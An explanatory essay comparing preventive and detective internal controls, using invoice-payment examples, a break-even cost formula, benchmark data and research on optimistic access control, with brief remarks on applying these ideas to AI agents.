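# Why organizations detect and correct errors rather than block them in advance, and what this means for AI agents

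## What is the difference between blocking an error and catching it afterward?

Accountants use the term "internal control" for the routines that keep an organization's money, records and conduct in order, such as rules about who may sign for what and which figures someone must compare. Some routines stop a bad action before it takes effect, while others let the action go ahead and look for mistakes or abuse later, so that someone can repair the damage. Almost every sizable organization uses both, and much of designing a control system is deciding which risks to handle in advance and which to handle afterward.

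Firms now face the same decision with AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A firm can require approval for each action, or it can let the agent work and check the results. Accountants already have terms for these options. US federal agencies take theirs from GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), a manual from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The manual is known as the Green Book, and its current edition took effect with fiscal year 2026. It adapts a framework for organizations of all kinds from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2012) is a late draft of that framework, which came out in final form in 2013.

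### One payment to one supplier

Suppose a furniture maker starts buying steel tubing from a new supplier, at $8,000 a delivery. Before the first order, a purchasing officer confirms that the supplier exists and owns the bank account on its paperwork before adding it to the list of suppliers that the payment software accepts. When an invoice arrives, the software compares the unit price with the price on the purchase order. COSO uses this comparison as its example of an automated approval, in which an invoice within a set tolerance goes straight to payment and one outside the tolerance goes to a person who investigates. Finally, the accounts clerk may release up to $10,000 on his own authority, and anything larger needs a manager's signature.

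These are all preventive controls, because the payment has to pass them before any money moves. GAO defines a preventive control as one that exists to "avoid an unintended event or result before it occurs".

Once the bank sends the $8,000 on 3 March, the firm can only find out whether it should have paid. The checks that do this are called detective controls. At the end of the month, an accountant does a bank reconciliation, comparing the firm's record of payments with the bank's statement to find entries that are missing from either or differ in amount. This would expose a payment that nobody recorded, or one that the firm recorded as $8,000 but the bank sent as $80,000. Once a quarter, an internal auditor also samples perhaps 60 payments and asks to see the order, delivery note and invoice for each.

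If the auditor finds a payment that should not have gone out, the firm asks for the money back or deducts it from the supplier's next invoice. Both are corrective controls, which eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Types and Functions of Internal Controls* defines as the steps that fix what detective controls have found. The chapter's examples include adjusting the books, restoring lost data and retraining staff.

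GAO doesn't use this separate category, because it includes correction in its definition of a detective control. The purpose of such a control is to discover a problem and correct it in good time, and its effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction comes. That seems right, since if nobody acts on the auditor's finding, the firm has only a record of its loss. GAO also distinguishes between dealing with the event, by getting the $8,000 back, and dealing with the weakness in the process that let it happen. A firm that tightens its software after finding a bad payment is using the result of a detective control to build a preventive one.

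All this takes several people, and a small firm may not have them. GAO says approving transactions, holding the money and keeping the books should be done by different people, which auditors call segregation of duties. If a firm has too few people for that, it says management should design an alternative, usually called a compensating control. eCampusOntario suggests closer supervisory review, periodic outside audits or rotating duties among staff. If the furniture maker had a single bookkeeper who added suppliers, entered invoices and released payments, the owner might read the bank statement line by line every week.

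The owner does this reading after the money has gone, so it is a detective control used in place of a preventive one. GAO also provides for cases where managers conclude that a preventive control would deal better with a risk but cannot put one in place. It expects these cases to be rare, but when they arise, managers are to strengthen their detective controls and run them sooner.

### How a check goes wrong

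Now suppose the supplier is unsure whether its first invoice arrived, so it sends the invoice again on 10 March. Its billing system adds a letter to the invoice number. GAO recommends unique invoice numbers as a guard against paying twice, but the furniture maker's software treats 4471 and 4471-B as separate bills. The unit price matches the purchase order and the amount is under the clerk's limit, so he pays another $8,000 on 17 March.

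This is a miss, or false negative, which is a harmful action that a control lets through or fails to notice. Nobody broke a rule, and every preventive control worked as the firm had set it up. The bank reconciliation also misses the duplicate, because the books and the bank both show two payments. The auditor catches it by asking for a second delivery note and finding that there isn't one.

Controls miss errors like these because of what they cover. COSO describes a purchasing manager who reviews every purchase above $1 million. Her review helps limit the size of any one error, but she never looks at smaller purchases. An automated check of every purchase order against the price list covers all purchases but tests only the price. COSO uses the term "precision" for how exactly a control prevents or detects what it is meant to, and ties it to how much risk the organization will tolerate.

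A control can also block or flag a legitimate action, which is called a false positive. In April the supplier adds a fuel surcharge that the furniture maker had agreed to by telephone. The unit price now falls outside the tolerance, so the software holds the invoice. The clerk spends an hour establishing that nothing is wrong, and the supplier waits six days for its money. Narrowing the tolerance would stop more overcharges but also hold up more legitimate invoices, while widening it would reduce both.

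Friction is the broader term, covering all the time, delay and effort that a control imposes on legitimate work, including work it never flags. A valid invoice for $12,000 still has to wait until the manager comes back from holiday to sign it. Detective controls cause some friction too. The auditor may query two genuine deliveries that cost the same, and the clerk then has to find the paperwork. But the supplier was paid weeks earlier and never hears of the query. Firms give heavy weight to who has to wait, and for how long, when they compare the cost of the two approaches.

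The drawback of a detective control is that nobody knows anything is wrong until the error is found. The clerk made the second payment on 17 March and the auditor found it on 25 June, so the exposure window was 100 days. The loss can grow in that time. The supplier may keep sending its invoices twice, or it may go out of business before returning the money. A deliberate thief would have had 100 days to steal again. If the accountant searched every month for equal payments to the same supplier, she would cut the window to about a month without blocking any payments.

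The last basic term is the recovery rate, the share of a detected loss that the organization gets back or undoes. If the supplier returns $6,000 of the $8,000 and disputes the rest, the recovery rate is 75%. But suppose a different supplier also sent an $8,000 invoice twice, and the duplicate payment fell outside the auditor's sample. The firm has now lost $16,000 and recovered $6,000, or 37.5%, while its own figures still show 75%. Because the rate leaves out undetected losses, a firm can have a high recovery rate even if it detects few of its losses. GovCWiki's *Types of Internal Controls* says organizations want to stop fraudulent payments early because chasing funds that have already left takes time and money, and the outcome is uncertain.

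### Before or after what?

The definitions so far distinguish blocking an error from catching it afterward by timing, but they don't specify which event the timing is measured against. The same review can therefore count as either, depending on which harm one has in mind. Suppose a clerk enters an $8,000 invoice as $80,000 on Monday, and the firm pays its bills on Fridays. On Wednesday, a supervisor reviewing the week's entries spots the extra zero. She has detected a wrong entry, since the error was already in the books, and prevented a wrong payment, since the money had not left.

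Official definitions differ slightly on where prevention ends and detection begins. COSO defines a preventive control as one that acts when the problem first arises, for instance as the clerk records a transaction. A detective control acts after the initial processing but "before the ultimate objective has concluded". COSO's examples of an objective are issuing financial reports and completing a manufacturing process. By this definition, the supervisor's Wednesday review is detective, even though it saves the money.

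*AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditors of listed companies, is concerned with misstatements in a company's financial statements. A preventive control aims to stop errors or fraud that could cause a misstatement, and a detective control aims to find errors or fraud that have already happened. An accountant whose April reconciliation reveals that somebody stole $50,000 in March may be too late to save the cash, but she still has time to get the annual accounts right. For readers of those accounts, her reconciliation has prevented the harm.

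An agency can often use the same technique either to block errors or to catch them afterward. For this reason, GAO warns that its separate lists of preventive and detective examples are only illustrative. Data matching, in which staff compare one set of records with another, is on both lists. An agency that matches applicants against a database before paying them is preventing improper payments. If it runs the same match a month later, it is looking for people it should not have paid.

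So anyone who calls a control preventive should also say what it prevents. For the furniture maker, the most important moment is when the bank sends the money. Before then, the firm can correct a mistake by itself, by deleting an entry or cancelling a payment run. Afterward it needs somebody else to cooperate, and that person may be unwilling, bankrupt or a thief. Other kinds of action have a similar point, though it is often harder to identify.

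### How common detective controls are

GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls before detective ones because, it says, preventive controls generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. The 2025 edition of its guidance puts new emphasis on this order. The claim about cost may not hold in general, since it depends on quantities that differ greatly from one process to another.

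Even people who accept the advice keep plenty of detective controls. Nancy Nasca, an internal auditor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, rates them as just as important as preventive controls in *To “prevent” or “detect” that is the question*, because any control can break down, however well the process is designed. The University of Florida's *Types of Internal Controls* adds that detective controls supply evidence that the preventive ones are working. For example, the furniture maker's quarterly audit sample finds bad payments and also shows the firm whether supplier approval and the payment limit are working.

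The best available figures on the mix come from APQC, a nonprofit that collects benchmarking data from companies. Its measure, which APQC's *Achieving the Right Mix of Preventive and Detective Controls* (2025) presents to finance leaders, is the percentage of an organization's primary controls that are detective in nature. APQC's *What are Internal Controls in Accounting?* gives results from nearly 500 organizations:

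| Position among organizations | Detective share of primary financial controls |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 28.6% |
| Median | 38.2% |
| 75th percentile | about 50% |

APQC calls the middle figure an average, but it is the median. An earlier round of the benchmark, with more than 500 companies, had broadly similar results. NSAC's *How Many of Your Primary Controls Are Preventive?* (2021) reports that preventive controls made up 70% of the total at the 75th percentile and 45% at the 25th. If all the other controls were detective, their share ranged from about 30% to 55% across the middle half of companies.

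These percentages count controls and don't measure the losses each one stops. At the furniture maker, supplier approval and the monthly reconciliation each count as one control, even if approval keeps out a hundred times as much fraud. The percentages also don't show whether a firm has many detective controls because it has chosen to let errors through and fix them later, or because it blocks many errors and wants to know whether the blocking works. APQC itself says that organizations should not treat the figures as performance targets, since the right mix varies with risk tolerance, industry and the complexity of the operation.

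Still, the benchmark puts bounds on the claim that organizations rely on catching errors afterward. Detective controls make up well over a third of the main financial controls in the typical organization, which is too many to be an afterthought, but they reach half or more in only about a quarter of organizations.

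## When does catching errors cost less than blocking them?

Managers can test GAO's claim that preventive controls are generally more cost-efficient by comparing the cost of blocking errors in a particular process with the cost of detecting and correcting them. For each approach, they add up the cost per action of checks, disruption to legitimate work, and remaining losses. They can also use these totals to calculate the break-even loss per harmful action, above which blocking costs less.

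### The cost per action

Suppose a firm has a process with many similar actions, such as paying invoices. A share q of them are harmful, and each costs the firm L if nobody stops or repairs it.

A firm that blocks pays k_p to check every action. The check wrongly stops a share a of the legitimate actions, and each of these false positives costs F in staff time and delay. It also misses a share b of the harmful actions, and the firm bears the whole loss on those. The expected cost of blocking, per action, is therefore:

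k_p + (1 − q)·a·F + q·b·L

A firm that detects pays k_d per action for its later checks. These raise false alarms on a share a_d of legitimate actions, at a cost of G each. G is usually smaller than F, since nobody is waiting for an answer. The checks find a share s of the harmful actions, and the firm recovers a share r of the loss on each one it finds. On average it is left with L(1 − s·r) per harmful action. Each case it finds also costs R to put right, in phone calls, letters and perhaps lawyers' fees. The expected cost of detecting is:

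k_d + (1 − q)·a_d·G + q·[L(1 − s·r) + s·R]

The values below are illustrative and don't describe any real firm. One action in a thousand is harmful, so q is 0.1%.

| | Blocking | Detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check, per action | k_p = $4 | k_d = $0.20 |
| Legitimate actions wrongly flagged | a = 2% | a_d = 1% |
| Cost of each wrong flag | F = $50 | G = $10 |
| Harmful actions missed | b = 10% | 1 − s = 30% |
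| Loss recovered on each harmful action found | no loss occurs | r = 60% |
| Repair cost for each harmful action found | none | R = $200 |

Suppose a harmful action costs $1,000. Blocking costs $4 for the check, $1 for false positives and 10 cents for misses, or about $5.10 per action. Detecting costs 30 cents for checks and false alarms, 14 cents for repairs and 58 cents for losses the firm never recovers, or about $1.02. Blocking prevents far more of the loss, but the firm spends $5 per action to prevent most of an expected loss of only $1.

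Even detection does not quite pay for itself at this level. A firm with no checks would lose $1 per action, slightly less than the $1.02 it spends with them. If recovered money is the only benefit, the audit starts to pay for itself when a harmful action costs about $1,050. A firm that audits smaller payments needs another reason to do so, such as discouraging theft or finding software faults.

### The break-even loss

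Both costs rise with L, but the cost of detecting rises faster. For each dollar at stake in a harmful action, blocking leaves the firm with an average loss of 10 cents and detecting leaves it with 58 cents. Setting the two costs equal and solving for L gives the break-even loss, L*:

L* = [k_p − k_d + (1 − q)(a·F − a_d·G) − q·s·R] / [q(1 − s·r − b)]

The numerator is the extra cost of running the preventive control, minus the repair bills it saves. The denominator is the extra share of losses it avoids. The formula applies only when 1 − s·r exceeds b, meaning that detection leaves the firm with more of the loss than blocking does. If a firm could find and recover 95% of its losses while its approvals missed 10% of harmful actions, detection would leave it with a smaller loss than blocking, however large the original loss. Blocking could then be the better choice only if it were cheaper to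 run.

With the illustrative values, the numerator is about $4.56 and the denominator is 0.00048, so the break-even loss is about $9,500. If the firm can recover nothing, because a thief has spent the money or the action can't be undone, the break-even loss falls to about $5,100.

The frequency of harm has a much larger effect, because the firm pays for the preventive check on every action but benefits only on the harmful ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the break-even loss rises to about $98,000. If one in 100 is harmful, it falls to about $690.

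High volume also tends to favor detection. A firm has to write a search for duplicate payments only once, so the search costs less per payment as the firm grows, while a manager who approves payments individually spends just as long on each one. Automated preventive checks also cost less per payment at high volume, so they could reduce detection's advantage.

GAO's general advice is therefore sound where errors are common, or where losses are large and hard to recover, but poor for a process with many small payments, few errors and suppliers who return money when asked.

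A manager will rarely know all these values, but the break-even loss depends more on q than on F or the miss rate of the approvals. Doubling F to $100 raises the break-even loss only to about $11,600, and doubling the miss rate raises it to about $12,000. A tenfold error in estimating q changes the break-even loss roughly tenfold.

### Why firms approve large payments and sample small ones

L varies a great deal within a single process. The furniture maker from the earlier example might pay one invoice for $50 and another for $50,000, and the amount at risk is roughly the amount of the invoice. It can therefore use both approaches. Suppose it makes 10,000 payments a year, of which 9,500 are for $1,000 and 500 are for $30,000. With the values above, its yearly costs would be:

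| Policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Approve every payment in advance | $52,400 |
| Check every payment afterward | $18,600 |
| Approve the $30,000 payments and check the rest afterward | $13,700 |

This is the logic behind approval thresholds, such as the furniture maker's rule that a manager must sign for anything above $10,000.

US government agencies have long applied a similar test to the bills they pay. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) describes it in a letter to the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays military contractors. An agency compares the cost of examining every voucher before payment with the cost of examining only a sample plus the projected losses from errors in the rest. The agency may sample if that costs less in total, but in 2003 it could sample only vouchers of up to $2,500.

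The Defense service wanted to raise this ceiling to $500,000. It handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. A team equivalent to 6.5 full-time staff would examine every manually processed voucher of $500,000 or more, along with a sample of the others. Because so much of the money was in a few large vouchers, the service expected the team to cover 53% of the dollars, up from 6.5%. It expected to save $4.2 million a year.

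GAO refused, though it did not object to thresholds in general. The service's reviewers had found errors in 13.4% of the 15,021 vouchers they examined over ten months, including about $4.8 million in overpayments. That is roughly $320 per voucher examined, which suggests checking was well worth the money. But the service could not show how it had chosen those vouchers, so nobody could use them to project losses on the rest, as the test requires. GAO also thought the agency had based the $500,000 threshold on the size of the team rather than on the risk and error rate it could accept.

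Agencies could also pay some bills before confirming that the goods had arrived, a procedure known as fast pay. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) lists the conditions. An invoice could not exceed $25,000, and distance and poor communications had to make it impractical to wait for proof of delivery. The supplier also needed a good record with the agency and must have agreed to repair or replace anything unsatisfactory. The dollar limit keeps L low, while the requirements on suppliers keep q low and r high.

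A payment's size is only a rough guide to whether it should be checked, because some payments look more suspicious than others. *Removable Defects* (2026), which covers when an automated system should act and when it should escalate to someone else, uses a rule that C. K. Chow developed in 1957 and 1970. The threshold for escalating depends on the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. If a false alarm costs $50, a $1,000 payment is worth holding if its chance of being harmful exceeds about 5%. For a $50,000 payment, the threshold is 0.1%. Since that is the average rate of harm in the example, the firm should hold such a payment even if nothing about it looks odd. *Removable Defects* concludes that designers should make these thresholds adjustable, so that a system can become more cautious as the stakes rise.

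European payment law considers both the amount and the risk of a payment when deciding whether it needs an identity check. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) generally requires payers to prove their identity with elements such as a password, a device or a fingerprint. It exempts small purchases and larger online payments that a provider's software rates as low risk. Consult Hyperion (2017), a payments consultancy, explains that a lower fraud rate entitles a provider to skip the check on larger payments, and that a provider whose fraud rate is too high for two consecutive quarters loses the low-risk exemption. This is consistent with the break-even formula, in which L* rises as q falls.

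British regulators recently left more of this decision to the banks. From 2021, a shopper could pay up to £100 by tapping a card and had to enter a PIN after spending £300 or tapping five times, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) removed these limits on 19 March 2026, although banks held off changing their own at first. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* cites better payment technology and better-established fraud controls. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) adds that a significant rise in fraud could indicate that a provider is using the new exemption for payments it doesn't cover. So a bank learns whether its limit is too high from the fraud that its detective controls find.

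### Why firms use both on the same payment

A firm can also approve a payment in advance and audit it afterward. Suppose the furniture maker's approvals miss 10% of harmful payments, and its audit finds 70% of those. Adding the audit costs about 31 cents per payment and recovers an average of 42% of the loss on each missed payment. The audit pays for itself once a harmful payment costs more than about $7,500.

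In this example, auditing alone is cheapest for losses between about $1,050 and $9,300, and combining it with approval is cheapest above that. Approval alone is never cheapest, because it costs less than auditing only for losses above $9,500, where using both costs even less. A loss large enough to justify approval is usually also large enough to justify auditing for the few cases that approval missed.

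This result depends on the audit finding errors that the approver missed. A convincing forged delivery note may fool both the approver and the auditor. If the audit catches only 35% of the harmful payments that the approver misses, it is worth adding only when the loss exceeds about $14,600, and approval alone is cheapest for losses between $9,500 and $14,600. A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first, such as a phone call to the warehouse instead of another look at the invoice.

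### Cushing's reliability model

Accounting researchers began to describe internal control this way in the 1970s. Barry Cushing at the University of Illinois presented an early model in *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems* (1973), followed by a journal article in 1974. He borrowed from reliability theory, which engineers use to calculate the chance that a system of imperfect parts will work.

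Vasarhelyi (1980), in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*, reproduces Cushing's equations. Each control changes the probability that a record is correct. If that probability is p before the control, then afterward, with letters that match the cost formulas, it is:

p·[1 − a(1 − d)] + (1 − p)·s·c

Here a is the chance that the control flags a correct record, and d is the chance that somebody notices the false alarm before changing anything. The control flags a wrong record with probability s, and the correction then works with probability c. In a chain of controls, the result of each one is the p for the next. If there are several types of error, the probability that the record has no errors is the product of the results for each type.

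In the model, a control can introduce more errors than it fixes. Suppose a firm has 100,000 records, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its control flags 2% of the correct records and 70% of the wrong ones. Staff recognize 90% of the false alarms but turn the rest into errors, and they successfully correct 95% of the wrong records flagged. The control then fixes 1,330 errors and introduces 196, leaving 866. But if only 100 records were wrong, the same control would fix about 67 errors and introduce about 200, leaving more than twice as many as before. The cost formulas above omit this effect because they treat a false positive only as wasted time.

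*A Stochastic Model of the Internal Control System* (Yu and Neter, 1973), from the same university's working paper series, presents a similar model. It divides the work of an imaginary payroll department into 16 steps and tracks how errors enter and leave the documents at each one. The department uses both kinds of control. A foreman and a controller review documents before the paychecks go out, and someone reconciles the bank account each month. In one of the paper's invented examples, the controller rejects 1% of the clean documents and only about a fifth of the faulty ones.

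Later researchers used such models to decide which controls to buy and where to put them. Robinson (1981), in *An Integer Goal Programming Methodology for Multiple Objective Cost/benefit Analysis*, counted the costs of installing and operating controls, searching for errors and correcting them. He found that the cheapest system is often not the most effective one. Ballou and Pazer (1987), in *Cost/quality tradeoffs for control procedures in information systems*, added a penalty for each error that the controls failed to find and fix.

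Helal (1983), in *An Application of Reliability Engineering Concepts*, applied a model to two hypothetical accounting systems and found that placing controls early lowered total cost, while placing them near the end left fewer errors in the output. An early check saves people from doing further work on a bad record, but it cannot catch mistakes they make later.

Few practitioners took up these models. Guan and Levitan (2012), in *A Model for Investigating Internal Control Weaknesses*, blame the models' simplifying assumptions and the probabilities they required, which were expensive to collect and had to be estimated again whenever a system changed. The break-even formula's inputs are also hard to estimate. A firm cannot calculate its miss rate from its own records, because they don't identify the errors that nobody found. It would have to plant test errors or examine a random sample very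 thoroughly. For most firms, the formula will be more useful for deciding which quantities to investigate than for setting an exact dollar threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

The most disputed assumption was that controls fail independently. Multiplying two controls' chances of failure gives the chance that both fail only if one failure doesn't make the other more likely. If a purchasing officer and an accounts clerk conspire to steal, separating their duties offers no protection, however reliable each would have been alone. According to Vasarhelyi, George Bodnar raised this problem in 1975 but didn't resolve it satisfactorily.

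Harmful actions can also share a cause. One wrong bank account number in a supplier's file may misdirect 50 payments before anyone notices. The formula would count these as 50 separate events of moderate size, but one check on the bank details would have prevented them all, so L for that check should be the total of the 50 payments.

The formula also treats L as fixed, when in practice a loss may grow throughout the exposure window. Stallman, writing about cost control in accounting, says that preventive controls mainly affect how often problems occur, while detection and correction affect how long they last. Suppose an employee steals $1,000 a week and each audit has a 70% chance of exposing him. On average, he will take about $12,000 before he is caught if the audits are quarterly and about $4,000 if they are monthly. More frequent audits cost more, so the firm has to choose k_d and L together.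 *Optimal Timing of Account Audits in Internal Control* asks managers how much accumulated error they can tolerate, then calculates how often they must audit to stay within that limit.

Faster detection can also bring more false alarms. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models the use of decoys to catch employees who misuse their access to a computer system. Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false detections but gives a real attacker more time. As damage becomes more serious relative to false alarms, the arrangement that minimizes losses uses at least as many decoys and accepts a higher chance of flagging innocent people. Longer monitoring is not always better, because false detections accumulate and eventually outweigh the extra attackers caught.

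An average is also misleading when a single loss could bankrupt the firm. Suppose one payment in ten million causes a $20 million loss. With the other values unchanged, the break-even loss is about $98 million, so detection appears much cheaper. But a firm with $5 million in capital that makes 100,000 payments a year has a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year from this risk alone. It could reasonably pay for blocking, especially since it would no longer exist to pursue the money after a bankruptcy.

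People also respond to controls, so q depends partly on which controls the firm chooses. An employee who knows that payments above $10,000 need a signature may submit three false invoices for $9,000 each. The European card rules guard against this by limiting the number or total value of consecutive payments without a check. Audits can deter people too, but the best audit for deterrence differs from the best audit for finding money, because an auditor who looks only at the largest payments will miss anyone who steals small amounts. *The Four Roles of Sampling in Auditing* (Ijiri and Kaplan, 1969) contrasts "protective" sampling, which covers as many dollars as possible, with "preventive" sampling, which takes random items from every area to discourage fraud.

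Finally, L includes only what the firm itself loses. If a harmful action costs the firm $1,000 and its customers $50,000, the firm saves money by detecting such actions rather than blocking them, even though the total loss is more than five times the break-even figure.

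## What does blocking cost the people who have to work with it?

The break-even formula includes the cost of checking and the cost of each legitimate action that a preventive control wrongly stops. A control budget often covers only the checking. Other people bear the remaining cost in time spent waiting for a signature, arguing against a refusal or looking for a way around the rule, and nobody bills the finance department for that time.

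*Laissez-faire File Sharing* (Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of role-based access control, in which an employee's job determines which files and systems she can use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology funded a report of more than 100 pages on its economic benefits. The researchers measured the time administrators spent adding employees, removing them and changing their permissions. They also counted the time new employees lost before they had an account, but left out other burdens on users, such as waits for access and legitimate work that the rules prevented.

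Leaving out these costs can change which control looks cheaper. In the invoice example, approving a payment costs $4, mostly for the manager's time. Suppose waiting for her approval also costs the rest of the firm an average of $3 per payment in reminders, late deliveries and lost discounts. The break-even loss then rises from about $9,500 to about $15,700. If a harmful payment costs $12,000, a finance department that counted only its own $4 would require approval, even though auditing would be cheaper for the firm.

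False refusals are also easy to underestimate. With the values in the invoice example, approvals hold about 22 legitimate payments for every harmful one they stop. At $50 of disruption each, that comes to about $1,100 per harmful payment stopped. Someone who reviews held payments all day will find nearly all of them legitimate and may stop reading carefully. The same can happen to someone who has to approve every step an AI agent takes.

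A firm may not know how many of its refusals were wrong. If a bank declines a genuine card payment, the shopper may use another bank's card. Unless she complains, the first bank can't easily tell its mistake from a fraud it prevented. Blocking can also create work for people the firm doesn't pay. When an insurer requires prior authorization for a treatment, the doctor's staff do much of the paperwork.

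### The risk of refusing access

Security system designers try to reduce the risk of letting people see or change data, but they rarely consider the risk of preventing them from doing so. Povey (1999) made this point about Unix operating systems in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*.

His example is an employee who comes to work early to meet a critical deadline. Somebody has changed the printer's configuration, so he can't print his project proposal, and he can't find the system administrator. Ordinary users shouldn't normally edit the configuration file, but that morning the firm could lose more by stopping him than by letting him try.

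Povey divides the actions users might want to take into three classes. The system explicitly allows legitimate actions and explicitly forbids dangerous ones, because they represent accidental damage or malice. Questionable actions may be proper, but they require privileges the user doesn't normally have. Editing the printer file is questionable, and a conventional system blocks it just as it would block sabotage.

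The employee could ask an administrator to make the change, if he could find one with time to help. An administrator can also set up a program in advance to perform a particular task with higher privileges, but nobody is likely to do that for a printer fault that may happen once. These programs also create risks, since many run with full control of the machine and attackers look for flaws in them.

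Povey proposes "optimistic" access control, which assumes that most requests are legitimate. A questionable action may run if the system logs it and a compensating transaction can reverse it. This is a second operation that returns the data to a valid state, such as putting back the old printer file. The system must also confirm who the user is, and users must not be able to alter the log. An administrator later reads the log, and if she thinks the edit was unreasonable, she can restore the file, warn or punish the employee, or withdraw his permission.

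Povey built a prototype called tudo. Before a user changes a file, tudo copies it and keeps enough information to restore the old version. If an administrator grants someone broad permission with recovery switched on, tudo blocks any action it can't reverse. This is still a preventive control, but it tests whether the firm could repair the damage, so the administrator doesn't have to predict every task the person might need to do. She still has to grant the permission beforehand, though, so tudo wouldn't help the employee with the broken printer if she had never given him access to it.

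Povey considered this approach more suitable for collaborative work under time pressure, such as health care, where a doctor may need a patient's record in an emergency. He thought strict prevention should remain in accounting and financial systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit of flexibility. He also expected organizations to combine the two, with strict rules for general use and a limited set of reversible exceptions.

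Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, propose a different way to divide prohibitions. Their system always enforces "core" prohibitions, which prevent disasters. Other prohibitions only make it harder for an attacker to break the core ones, and the system enforces these once a threshold is crossed. The threshold depends partly on the user's history and how much the organization trusts the user.

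### Where people go when a system stops them

Employees who can't get permission may work around the rules. Johnson and colleagues argue that strict rules about file sharing can therefore make an organization less secure. If people can't give a colleague access to a shared folder, they email the file, copy it to a USB stick or share their own password. The organization can then no longer see who opened the file, store it securely or back it up.

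Several small studies looked at how employees share files. At one industrial research laboratory, 55 of 56 employees said they shared files most often by email. In a separate survey of ten people at the same laboratory, email accounted for 43% of sharing and shared folders for 16%. People who did use shared folders went back to email when they couldn't grant someone permission. Researchers also interviewed 17 employees of HP Labs and the investment bank Merrill Lynch, all of whom used USB sticks.

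In *Ad-hoc Guesting*, Dalal, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that company policies rarely covered the ways these people needed to share information. According to Johnson and colleagues, all ten used email for some sharing, and some even sent snippets of code to a personal account to work on at home. They had trouble most often when they shared files with outside consultants or other groups in the same company, gave somebody short-term access, or moved files between their own devices. These are ordinary office tasks, but a central administrator may have to treat each one as an exception.

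Email is also convenient, so its popularity doesn't by itself show that strict rules drove people to it. The people who switched to email after failing to grant permission are better evidence, but there were few of them. Johnson and colleagues also point out that stolen laptops accounted for 116 of the 570 data breaches reported to one public database in 2008, exposing 2.6 million records. These thefts show how much an organization can lose when files leave its central storage, but not how many of those files were on laptops because of access rules, or whether stricter organizations lost more data than lenient ones.

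The invoice example shows roughly how much avoidance a firm can tolerate. Suppose a harmful payment costs $20,000. Approving payments in advance costs about $7 per payment, including remaining losses, while auditing them afterward costs about $12. Now suppose some employees get tired of waiting and buy through a channel that nobody checks. If one purchase in a thousand is harmful, each unchecked purchase loses $20 on average. Once about 39% of purchases have moved to that channel, approval no longer costs less than auditing. If a harmful payment costs $12,000, approval loses its advantage at about 21%. These figures assume that nobody avoids the audit, which is more plausible for employees in a hurry than for thieves.

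Some workarounds also damage the records that detective controls rely on. If the furniture maker's manager lends the clerk her password before she goes on holiday, the system will record her approval for every large payment he makes. The firm has lost its preventive control, but an auditor who relies on those records will think the control still works.

Johnson and colleagues would let the owner of a file decide who can use it. Their "laissez-faire" system has five requirements:

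- Owners shouldn't have to give up rights over a file to put it in the system.
- They can share it with anyone, inside or outside the organization.
- They can easily see who has access and who made each change.
- The system stores files reliably and enforces the owner's choices.
- It avoids unnecessary obstacles to sharing.

Administrators can still set the default permissions and warn people who are about to break a policy. An owner who disagrees can override the warning, and the administrator can find out. If the owner had emailed the file instead, the administrator might never know.

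Under laissez-faire sharing, a user needs someone who already has access to agree to give it. Povey's system is less restrictive in this respect, because it would let a user take access and answer for it later.

Making exceptions easy could allow stricter defaults. Johnson and colleagues built an extension to Microsoft Outlook that warned email senders when a recipient couldn't open a linked file and offered to grant permission. They hoped owners would keep more files private if sharing one took little effort. But Windows often prevented ordinary users from seeing some of the relevant permissions or making changes, so the extension could not always ensure that the recipient got access.

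### Lampson's case for retroactive security

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, argues more broadly in *Perspectives on Security* (2015) that access control doesn't work because its job is to say "No". He says this stops people from doing their work, so they relax the controls, usually too much, and nobody notices until there is a disaster. If he is right, the usual comparison overrates blocking, because a firm may put up with a strict rule for months and then lose most of the protection when an exasperated administrator gives everyone access.

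Lampson recommends "retroactive security", which focuses on what has happened instead of the many things that might. He says fear of jail, not locks, stops burglars, and the financial system depends on undoing bad transactions more than on vaults. Microsoft's *Retroactive Security*, a summary of one of his talks, also uses finance as the example of a system in which people can undo mistakes.

His list of what has worked in computer security gives this view less support. He counts passwords, firewalls and virtual machines as successes, by which he roughly means that they are widely used. All three keep people or programs out, or apart from one another. He counts intrusion detection, which looks for suspicious activity, as a failure. Wide use doesn't prove that a control is effective, but these examples make it hard to argue that experience has generally favored detection.

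Lampson's use of finance also seems to contradict Povey, who thought financial systems needed strict prevention. Both can be right, because an accountant can always correct the books even if the firm never gets the stolen money back.

### What later correction requires

Povey assumes that users generally behave well and seldom need to do anything questionable. The second assumption matters because somebody has to read the log. If 400 employees each override a rule once a week, and each override takes five minutes to review, that is about 33 hours of review a week. If nobody has time to do it, the employees just have more access than before.

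Deterrence also requires people the organization can identify and punish, which includes an employee who wants to keep her job but not an outsider with a stolen password. Schneier (2009) supports letting people take the access they need and auditing the results in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, and calls Wikipedia the ultimate example. One of his readers replied that an audit does little to deter someone who plans to steal data and disappear. Others pointed out that Wikipedia had begun to restrict who could edit some articles.

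The log has to cover everything relevant, and Povey's prototype didn't do this because a user could run tudo and an ordinary session at the same time, and tudo recorded nothing from the ordinary one. Suppose the user loosened the permissions on the file that controls user accounts with tudo, then said it was an accident. The administrator could restore the permissions, but she could never be sure what the user had done in the meantime.

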